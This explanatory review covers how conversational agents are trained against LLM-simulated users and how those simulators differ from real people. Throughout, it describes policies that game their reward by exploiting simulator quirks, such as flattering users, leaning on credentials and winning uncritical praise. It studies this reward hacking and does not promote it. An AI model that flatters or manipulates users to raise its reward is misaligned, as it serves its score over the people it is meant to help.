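# How conversational agents exploit the simulated users they are trained on

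## How simulated users are used to train conversational agents

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation. Developers use simulators to test conversational agents, such as chatbots and customer-service agents, and increasingly to train them. The simulator is now usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue any passage it is given. The assistant is also a language model. The two hold many thousands of conversations, each conversation gets a score, and training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring replies.

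Developers could in principle do all this with people, but people are slow, and *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that recruiting them for every run is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Recorded conversations are a poor substitute because each user message responds to what an earlier assistant wrote. Once the new assistant replies differently, the recording no longer contains the user's next message. Simulation is also safer, because it spares people the mistakes of a half-trained model. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes the purpose as improving assistants before real users meet them.

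### One training round

The training method is reinforcement learning. A model tries something and receives a number, called the reward, for how well it went. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe a representative training round in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used a language model to summarize what each person wanted in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. For example, a person might have wanted a text rewritten more concisely. Each summary serves as a hidden goal for the simulator, which writes an opening message. The policy (the assistant being trained) replies,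 and the two take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Two other language models then grade the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their grades is the reward used to update the policy before the next round.

The policy never receives the hidden goal, because real people seldom state everything they want in their first message. It has to infer the goal from what the simulated user writes, and it can learn to ask questions. The judges receive the goal so they can grade whether the conversation met the user's underlying need.

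In symbols, following Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, the policy π draws a reply y from the conversation history H. The simulator u then draws the next user message from the hidden context c, the history and that reply. Training changes the settings θ of the policy so as to raise

J(θ; u) = E[R(c, τ)],

where τ is the complete conversation, R is its reward and E is the average over many conversations. The simulator stays fixed throughout. The average therefore runs over conversations with this one simulator, and real people appear nowhere in the formula. If they would have reacted differently, the policy has no way of finding out during training.

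Most of the recent projects make the update with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that scored above the group's average. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, used eight attempts per task and computed, for each attempt i,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight attempts succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the successes get a value of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. Zhao and colleagues also left the user's messages out of the calculation so that the policy learns to produce only its own side of the conversation. An alternative, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), doesn't need a group of attempts. It learns from single replies, each labelled with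 a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

### What the simulator does, and who gives the score

In the round just described, the simulated user only writes messages, but it can also supply the rating. The two jobs are easy to confuse because one language model may do both, but the policy can exploit them in different ways. A simulator that writes unrealistic messages leads the conversation somewhere a real user would not have taken it, while bad ratings directly reward the policy for the wrong behavior.

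Emotional support suits ratings tied to the simulated user because the user's state of mind is the outcome that matters. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) trains a support agent in MindFlow, a simulated setting with its own rewards and rules for how the user's state changes. Phan and colleagues use a milder form of this approach. Their simulator writes a private thought before each public message, and another model, the coach, turns these thoughts and reactions into short notes on how the policy could have served the user better. The notes guide training alongside an ordinary task reward. After training, the assistant uses only the public conversation.

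A judge model is the usual choice when a conversation has no single right outcome, as in writing help or general advice. Suh and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a judge can overfit to that judge's biases, so they tested their assistants with three judge models they had not used in training. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LOGIGEN* that an agent trained to carry out tasks under a judge may learn to hold a convincing conversation without getting the task done.

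Their remedy is to check the result. In customer-service training, the agent works on a database of orders or bookings, and a program can compare the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. Zhao and colleagues used a similar check, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. An agent cannot easily pass such a check through persuasion, but the check is narrow. The tasks originally required the agent to tell the user certain facts, such as how many items of clothing were in stock, and Zhao and colleagues dropped that requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools. A full reward therefore shows that the database is correct, but not that the user got an answer.

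A policy can exploit a simulated user even when the simulator plays no part in scoring. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) score only the policy's final answer, against a reference answer. Their simulator can see the reference so that it can respond like a user who knows what they want. They found that ordinary instructed simulators tended to reveal the reference too early, and a policy can score higher by using what they reveal.

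### Role-played and fine-tuned simulators

The quickest way to build a simulated user is to tell an ordinary assistant model to act as one, which is called a role-played simulator. Suh and colleagues call it the dominant type in assistant training, and CollabLLM, a much-cited training method from 2025, used one. The instructions can be simple. Suh and colleagues' instructions include the lines "You are role-playing as a human USER" and "avoid being too detailed in your responses". They also built two more elaborate versions. One starts each conversation with a message that a real person wrote and has the model write only the later user turns. The other adds a personality drawn at random from a list, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.

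Role-play is popular largely because it needs no human data. The drawback is that the model playing the user was itself trained to be a helpful assistant, and some of that helpfulness remains in the role.

A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on messages that real users wrote. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, call this step role reversal, because the model learns to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far, instead of the assistant's reply. Suh and colleagues used the user messages in WildChat. Phan and colleagues added data in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They then trained the simulator to show 13 patterns of behaviour found in that data, such as gradually shifting the goal or refusing to answer clarifying questions.

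A fine-tuned simulator can imitate users only as well as its training messages represent them. The WildChat data that Suh and colleagues used came from people talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and users of a newer assistant may well behave differently. Many developers have no such records, or none for the product they are about to build, but those with a running service can train on their own users' conversations. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* that Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot named Ash, fine-tuned simulators on up to 160,000 sessions with its users. They used the simulators to test versions of the chatbot and left reinforcement learning for later.

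### From statistical users to present practice

Simulated users are older than language models. Around 2000, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert, then at AT&T Labs, used reinforcement learning to train a dialogue system for air-travel enquiries against a statistical user, essentially a set of probabilities for how a caller would respond to each kind of question. In 2007, Jost Schatzmann and colleagues introduced the agenda-based simulator, which keeps the user's goals in a stack and works through them using hand-written rules. According to Liu and colleagues, the rules were easy to control but laborious to write and hard to adapt to a new subject. From about 2016, neural networks trained on recorded dialogues partly replaced these rules. Since about 2023, developers have mostly used large language models, which can play a user on almost any topic from a paragraph of instructions.

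Using one of these simulated users inside the training loop of a tool-using agent is more recent still. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, presented MUA-RL in August 2025 as the first work to do so. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the customer and trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 165 shop and airline tasks from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases built for testing agents. Each conversation had at most 30 turns. A little over a year later, this setup is common. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), for instance, trains small agents on shop and booking tasks with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the customer.

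Developers of large general-purpose models report using simulated users at several stages. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model with 560 billion parameters. An automatic pipeline generated its tool-use tasks for reinforcement learning, each with a description, a user profile and a list of grading criteria, and the team added noise to imitate ambiguous and variable users. The report explicitly mentions user simulators at two other stages, producing example conversations and final testing. In testing, the team found that the simulator supplied with tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, sometimes behaved abnormally, and replaced it with GPT-4.1.

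NVIDIA uses simulated users mainly to produce training examples. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it generated 279,116 customer-service conversations across 838 subject areas, up from 15,588 across five for its previous, smaller model. The pipeline generates a company policy, a set of tools and a customer with a problem, then runs 16 simulated conversations for each case. A judge model identifies the successful ones, and cases where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed are discarded. Later reinforcement learning on this kind of task reuses stored conversations. The model trains on single turns and is rewarded for acting as the stored expert did. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes similar work for general chat, with a simulated user that follows hand-written strategies such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification.

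These differences in use affect how much harm a faulty simulator can do. With stored conversations, the fault enters training once, through the examples the developer kept. When a policy trains against a live simulator, it can try thousands of replies, and training reinforces whichever ones happen to get a good reaction. Live training gives a policy the most opportunity to find replies that exploit the simulator's faults, and most of the concern about simulated training is about this use.

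### Quirks and shared weaknesses

Simulator exploitation occurs when a policy raises its reward through errors in the simulated user rather than by serving people better. How such a policy performs with real users depends on whether they react to it as the simulated user did.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. Most people would reject the edit and ask for another, but the simulated user accepts it and compliments the assistant. A policy trained on enough such compliments stops editing well. The uncritical acceptance is a simulator-only quirk, and behaviour built on it fails with people. This produces a sim-to-real gap, a difference between how the policy performs with simulated users and with real ones.

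Suppose a simulated user gives its best ratings to an assistant that praises its plan to put all its savings into one company's shares. Many real people also like to hear their plans praised, so a policy that has learned to praise will do well with the simulator and may do just as well with them. This is a shared weakness, a reaction that the simulator has in common with at least some real people and that an assistant can use against their interests. Not everyone need react this way, since the same flattery may please one user and put off another.

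A simulator's quirks and the weaknesses it shares with real users call for different tests. A trial with real users should expose a quirk, since the ratings fall. It may well miss a shared weakness, because the policy has learned to satisfy users, so detecting one requires measuring how they fared afterwards. Greater realism also helps more with quirks than with shared weaknesses. A simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages should have fewer quirks than a role-played one, but if the people who wrote those messages were open to flattery, a faithful copy of them will be too.

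## How simulated users differ from real ones in ordinary conversation

A direct way to find a simulator's quirks is to compare its conversations with those of people given the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this with tau-bench, the airline and shop cases that Zhao and colleagues used for training. Each of the 165 cases has an instruction for the customer, such as returning an air purifier, a database of orders or bookings, and company rules for the agent. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer and had 31 language models play the same role in the same cases. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

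Three separate groups of people each covered all the cases, for 495 conversations in total. Comparing the groups shows how much people differ from one another, and a simulator can't reasonably be expected to match people more closely than they match each other.

### The User-Sim Index

The researchers compare behaviour on four dimensions, mostly by counting words and text patterns in the customer's messages. Communication style includes message length and politeness. Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early, for example how many order numbers and email addresses each message contains. Clarification covers hedging, expressions of certainty and questions back to the agent. Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach, such as offering an email address after a search by name fails.

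If M is the simulator's value on one of these counts and H is the value for people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which reaches 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of what people wrote but only 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote, for a score of about 7. The average of the scores within each dimension gives four numbers, D1 to D4.

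Two further parts concern results and opinions. The calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases by difficulty and averages the gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a satisfaction survey match people's answers. The User-Sim Index combines all six:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

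People compared with other people score 92.9. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0, and GPT-4o scores 69.3.

The total is only a rough guide, and less informative than the individual counts, because it gives equal weight to six rather different things. The error-reaction counts also cover all messages, whether or not the agent had just made an error. A language model screened the human conversations for quality. In a check on 51 of them, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable, so some genuine but awkward customers may be missing.

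### Politeness and volunteered information

Other studies also found simulated users too polite. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only the shop cases from tau-bench and found polite words in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, studied open-ended planning for trips, meals, gifts and learning a new skill. Their 146 participants held 2,124 conversations with an assistant, and simulated users held 1,856. The overall tone was polite in 99.8% of the simulated conversations but only 4.7% of the human ones, because nearly all the people wrote in a neutral tone.

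The simulated users also gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for real users. They promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 14% for real users. Real users gave no feedback in 72% of conversations.

Suppose the reward depends on how pleased the user sounds. A travel plan that ignores the budget then earns the same warm thanks as one that keeps to it, so the policy gains nothing by checking the budget. Promises could do more damage, because they may favour a confident list of instructions over an answer that admits doubt. (Polite agreement is a different matter from being persuaded, which other experiments measure directly.)

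Simulated users also tend to say more than people do. In one tau-bench case, the agent asked a customer for a name and postcode, and the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave these details in full sentences and added that it couldn't remember the order number, before the agent had brought it up again. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't necessarily fix this. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, included 4.8 order numbers and similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

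In the planning conversations, Wang and colleagues found that simulated users wrote 178 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, while people wrote 37. But the size of the difference depends on the task and the instructions. Seshadri and colleagues found almost no difference in the shop cases, where simulated messages averaged 13 words and messages from the various human groups averaged 11 to 15.

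When simulated users volunteer too much information, training rewards a policy for acting immediately, because a clarifying question uses up a turn and only gets information the user was about to give anyway. Real customers leave things out, and a policy trained on these simulated users may guess at the missing details when it should ask.

### An "easy mode" for agents

Simulated customers are also more patient than real ones. In an airline case, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The human customer twice answered "Wrong reservation" and refused to confirm the changes. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized for not knowing the right reservation number and then told the agent to add the bags to another booking. Across all cases, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and people made more accusations than any of the simulators.

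*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* calls the combined effect an "easy mode". The simulated customer supplies information early, works around the agent's errors and never gets properly annoyed, which removes much of what makes customer service hard. The agent completed 63.6% of cases with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. During training, such a customer would let a policy collect full reward for conversations in which the customer quietly repaired its mistakes, so the policy would get little practice at recovering by itself.

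Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people. Failures with people usually happened because the customer misunderstood something or carried out only part of the instruction. An agent trained on the simulated failures would therefore learn mainly to avoid its own mistakes, and would learn much less about helping a confused customer.

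The tau-bench researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini a more difficult simulated user by instructing it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 cases, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same cases. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and frustration became rarer. The simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

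### Different simulators and different people

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop cases and changed only the simulator. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking in between. A developer would probably take a nine-point rise between two versions of an agent for progress. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from Sonnet 4.5's greater ability and how much from its possible exposure to the published cases in training.

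They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the cases. They chose these cases so that simulated runs with GPT-4o succeeded half the time overall, with three cases at each of six difficulty levels. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated rate, but the differences were larger within difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on cases where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and with 39.0% on cases where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this would happen by chance, since each case had only five simulated runs and a few probably landed at 0% through bad luck.

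The simulator represented some groups much worse than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also completed a smaller share of the second group's cases (39.4%, compared with 50.6% for the first). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country, the gap was largest for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians, at 18.9 points each, compared with 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English.

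Training on such a simulator would reward a policy for serving the customers the simulator resembles, without penalizing poor service to everyone else. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite words sparingly, the match improved for Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English but got worse for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English.

### Losing track of the goal

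A simulated user can also deviate from its assigned goal. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the simulator accepts a refund in store credit although its instructions rule this out. To measure such lapses, the researchers split each user's instructions into parts, such as tasks, preferences and rules of behaviour, and had a language model check every part after each turn. The five open models they tested as simulators failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts.

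In a hand-checked sample of about 50 conversations with two small models, the simulator's most common failure was confusing or forgetting part of the goal (33% of failures). In another 23%, it contradicted its instructions, for example by inventing credit card details when it was supposed to have none. In the rest, it ended the conversation at the wrong time, ran out of turns, or fixated on one part of the goal.

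The simulators were much better at carrying out tasks than at staying in character. On the shop cases, the best of them, Llama-3.3-70B, completed or properly attempted 99.6% of its tasks but followed only 46.1% of its rules of behaviour, such as being a private person who reveals little. The measure is strict, because one lapse counts against the simulator for the rest of the conversation. Even so, a developer who tells the simulator to play a guarded customer may be training the agent on one who shares information freely.

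The effect on training depends on where the reward comes from. If the simulated user gives the rating and is content with store credit instead of the original refund, the policy learns a bad habit of steering customers toward whatever is easiest to provide. If a program checks the database for the refund, a policy that did everything right can get zero reward because the simulated user changed its mind, which mostly makes the reward noisier.

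Giving the simulator an updated list, before each message, of what it had and hadn't achieved raised the average success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points. Further training to keep track of the goal raised the rate by up to 14.1 points over the untrained model.

### Generous ratings

Simulated users rate assistants too highly. Wang and colleagues asked simulated users and people to score how practical an assistant's plans were, from 0 to 2. Simulated users gave an average of 1.997 and people 1.573. The two groups had partly different assistants, which could explain some of the gap, but independent human annotators who read the simulated conversations also gave a lower score, 1.820. The gap was larger for the variety of options in meal planning, where simulated users gave 1.588 and annotators gave the same conversations 0.653.

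With ratings so close to the maximum, GRPO has few differences between attempts to learn from, and those may have little to do with quality. A policy could also come to rely on a single approach, since the simulated user rates one as highly as several.

In the tau-bench survey, GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants did, by 55% of the scale's length, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task. Training on GPT-5.1's ratings would therefore give an agent too much credit for its manner.

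Checking the database avoids this inflation but agrees poorly with customers' judgements. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that received no reward from tau-bench's automatic check to be successful. They judged 33% of those that received full reward to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The association between reward and judgement was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

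This does not show that the check is usually wrong, because a customer cannot see the database and may leave happy with the wrong item on order. Some of the conversations that looked like failures but received full reward were correct refusals. When people reported that company policy had prevented the request and that the agent had explained why, the check gave full reward 81% of the time. But people's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1, so training an agent on the check alone does not reward improvement in any of these.

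### The range of user behaviour

A simulator could match real users' average behaviour and still act like the same user in every conversation. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compared the full range of behaviour of 24 simulators with that of real users. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave each simulator the same goals as the real users. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, leaving out the topic, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. To check the groups, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another, and identified the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

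If P(c) is the share of real conversations in group c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c)), with M(c) = (P(c) + Q(c))/2.

On a scale where zero means identical shares, two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and the closest on writing, UserLM-8B, by 0.411. UserLM-8B had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Part of the gap may come from the assistants, since the real users talked to older versions of ChatGPT and the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model.

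When simulating users in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting solutions and pointing out errors, so simulated users aren't always compliant. But it rarely produced terse, businesslike users who issue commands, and it produced too many enthusiastic, grateful ones. A policy trained on it would get little practice with curt users, and might learn to treat a lack of thanks as a sign that something had gone wrong.

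Mixing simulators sometimes helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues randomly chose Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence on coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226, still eight times the difference between two sets of real users. On writing it fell from 0.466 to 0.459. Combining Gemma-4-31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves much like it, gave a worse result than Gemma alone. Many of the simulators resemble one another, so a second one often adds few new kinds of user.

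### Whether more capable models simulate better

More capable models are not reliably better at simulating users. On the User-Sim Index, OpenAI's models broadly improved, from 58.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 70.9 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, and Claude Opus 4 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the clustering study, the largest Qwen model was the best of its family on coding, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 70-billion-parameter one.

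Seven simulators appear in both comparisons:

| Simulator | User-Sim Index (higher is closer to people) | Divergence on coding (lower is closer) | Divergence on writing (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.3 | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.7 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.3 | 0.334 | 0.533 |
| UserLM-8B | 61.7 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
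| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.5 | 0.247 | 0.531 |

Simulator rankings differ widely from one kind of conversation to another. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, came last of all 31 simulators on customer service and almost tied for first on coding. A good result on one kind of conversation is evidently a poor guide to results on another, so a developer would need to check a simulator against people on the task it will be used for.

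Assistant training is a likely reason why a model's ability doesn't carry over to simulating users. It teaches the model to write complete, well-organized and cooperative messages, whereas real users make little effort and phrase things oddly. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), who built UserLM-8B, write in *Flipping the Dialogue* that "better assistants yield worse simulators". When they fine-tuned simulators on real users' messages, those that started from a base model (one trained only to continue text) predicted the messages better than those that started from the same model after assistant training. In the clustering study, the base version of one small Qwen model also did better on writing, with a divergence of 0.557 against 0.609 for the assistant version. Mehri and colleagues call that result preliminary, since it covers one pair of models on one task.

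A model's ability still affects how well it follows instructions when simulating a user. In the goal-tracking experiments, the largest Llama model had the best average of the models tested without extra help. UserLM-8B's phrasing is realistic, but it sometimes opened a tau-bench conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which the tau-bench researchers attributed to its trouble with complicated instructions.

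Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as the assistant, solved 74.6% of coding and maths problems when another assistant model played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate of how GPT-4o would do with people. It may be, but an assistant can also fail because the simulated user explained the problem badly, and the lower score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

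## Whether simulated users are persuaded as people are

A simulated user may promise to follow the assistant's advice only to be polite. The user is persuaded if the advice changes what they believe, prefer or choose, and persuadability refers to how much these change and what causes the change. Persuadability affects training whenever the reward depends on what the user ends up thinking or doing. Examples include training agents built to persuade, a health coach rewarded when the user agrees to see a doctor, and a tutor rewarded when a student gives up a mistaken idea.

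Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking for an opinion before and after. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, ask people how much they agree with a claim, from 0 to 100. If the first answer is 50 or below, the persuader argues for the claim (s = 1), and otherwise against it (s = −1). The change in the persuader's direction is

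(b_post − b_pre) × s,

where b_pre and b_post are the answers before and after the conversation. Someone who starts at 70, hears the case against and ends at 55 has moved by 15 points.

Simulated users can match real people's average change in opinion without being persuaded in the same way. They might respond to different arguments, or they might all be persuaded by the same argument when real people would split over it. The size of the change affects how much reward an agent gets for a persuasive message. The arguments that simulated users respond to determine which messages are rewarded, and the variation between users determines whether a single message can persuade all of them.

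### How far simulated people move

*From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compares how much the same persuasion changes the attitudes of real and simulated people. The researchers tested 1,200 real people, 1,200 simulated people built from the real participants' data, and 1,200 invented personas. They tried to make each group more willing to act in environmentally friendly ways, using a personalized chatbot, a standard chatbot or a fixed written statement. The messages appealed to moral values, the person's future self or practical action, or used an approach chosen by the language model. Both artificial groups changed their stance significantly, while the real people's attitudes barely shifted. The simulations built from real data came closer to the human result than the invented personas, but they still overestimated the effect.

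A developer who had tested the chatbots only on the artificial groups would have concluded that they worked. But people can be persuaded on some subjects. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, short conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted people's opinions significantly more than control conversations on unrelated topics did. To be useful, simulated users would have to be persuadable on the same subjects as people, and simply making them harder to convince would not achieve that.

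The same tendency appears with political opinions. Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 structured dialogues between agents with different personalities in *Green Bots versus Red Bots* to see which styles of rhetoric succeeded. The broad patterns matched theory, but the shifts in belief were larger than human baselines. Such simulations could be good enough for ranking styles of rhetoric, but they are a poor basis for a reward that counts points of opinion change.

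Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, had 12 open models simulate 341 people from an earlier experiment. Each person had rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), seen what other participants thought, and could then revise the rating. The models received each person's demographic details and personality scores, along with what that person had seen. On average, the models changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes were only weakly related to those of the specific people they were simulating.

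To measure conformity, the researchers correlated how far a participant's first rating was from the average of the peer ratings shown with how much the participant then changed that rating. A higher correlation means that participants move toward their peers more consistently. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight of them. One small Llama model reached 0.55. The exception, a small Qwen model, scored −0.02, so it did not follow its peers.

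Some of the extra conformity may be noise. Both quantities subtract the first rating, so a random error in that rating raises the correlation even if the peers have no influence. The researchers had also set the models to give more varied answers than usual, which would make such errors more common. The larger average changes are harder to dismiss as noise, but they may partly reflect where the simulated people started, since one who starts at the wrong end of the scale has further to move. In 10 of 12 cases, the distribution of first ratings differed significantly from the human one. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, disagreed with the statements too often, and the others mostly agreed too much.

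### Starting opinions and updates

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, addressed this problem by separating the starting opinion from the update. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated their opinion on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models then simulated every participant individually.

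When the researchers told a model the participant's actual starting opinion, its answers were fairly accurate on average. Five of the six models showed no significant bias, and the sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, had a bias of only 0.12 points. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average bias, 0.01 points, though its answer for an individual participant was typically off by 0.82 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest typical error, 0.64 points.

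Part of that success was easy to achieve, because many participants kept their opinion after reading the comments, so a model that just repeated the starting opinion would often be right. When the models had to guess the starting opinion from the person's demographic details, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six failed. They put too many people near the middle of the scale and too few at the ends, and the opinions they then gave after the comments also differed significantly from the real ones.

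Even with the right starting point, the models made many one-point moves, whereas people tended either to stay put or to move a long way. The effect on training depends on how the developer writes the reward. Simulated users will reward the policy too often if any movement counts, and may reward it too seldom if only a complete change of mind counts.

Most training conversations involve several opinion updates. Even if a simulated user begins with a real person's opinion, by the second turn the model will have replaced it with a revision it generated. Each later update then starts from a less accurate opinion, so the simulated opinions are likely to move further from human ones, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. They tested only single updates, so they inferred this drift from their results and did not observe it.

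### Which arguments work

Users of the Reddit forum *ChangeMyView* post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark replies that change their mind with a symbol called a delta. This leaves an unusual record of what persuades people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Each pair answered the same post, but only one of the two replies had earned a delta. The researchers told eight models to play the author of the post and decide separately whether each reply had changed their mind.

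They scored the answers with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected from chance. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Since half of the replies had succeeded, chance agreement is 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the real authors on 58.9% of replies, which gives (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.079.

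These figures are low, but 1 would be an unreasonable target. A stranger guessing what would change a particular author's mind would also make many mistakes, and the models had no information about the authors beyond the post. The labels are also imperfect, because an author may have found a reply convincing without awarding a delta, or come round to it only after further discussion. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. This finding is more informative, because it suggests that the models share a way of judging arguments that people do not.

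Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both people and models. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in words and ideas that the original post had not used, while models were less likely to (the odds ratios were 1.15 for people and 0.91 for models, where a figure above 1 means that more novelty goes with more persuasion). Confident wording helped with people and made no clear difference to the models. Inclusive wording such as "we" and "our" made the models less receptive and had no reliable effect on people. The estimates for bullet points and similar formatting were nearly identical, at 1.05 for models and 1.06 for people, although Chen and colleagues count such formatting among the things that models favour.

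Chen and colleagues also sorted the replies by the three classical modes of persuasion: reasoning, emotion and credibility. Replies that relied on emotion alone convinced people 41.7% of the time and the models 24.3%, but there were only about 60 of these replies. The roughly 900 replies that combined all three modes convinced people 57.1% of the time and the models 65.9%. They conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility.

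Moore and colleagues' data on people show a similar pattern for credibility. In a group of 32 participants, the more GPT-5 tried to establish its trustworthiness or expertise, the less their opinions changed. The same negative association appeared in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. Neither result shows that claims of expertise cause people to resist, because a persuader may resort to such claims when a conversation is already going badly. But a policy trained on simulated users who defer to credentials would learn to present credentials, which might not persuade real people and might even make them harder to persuade.

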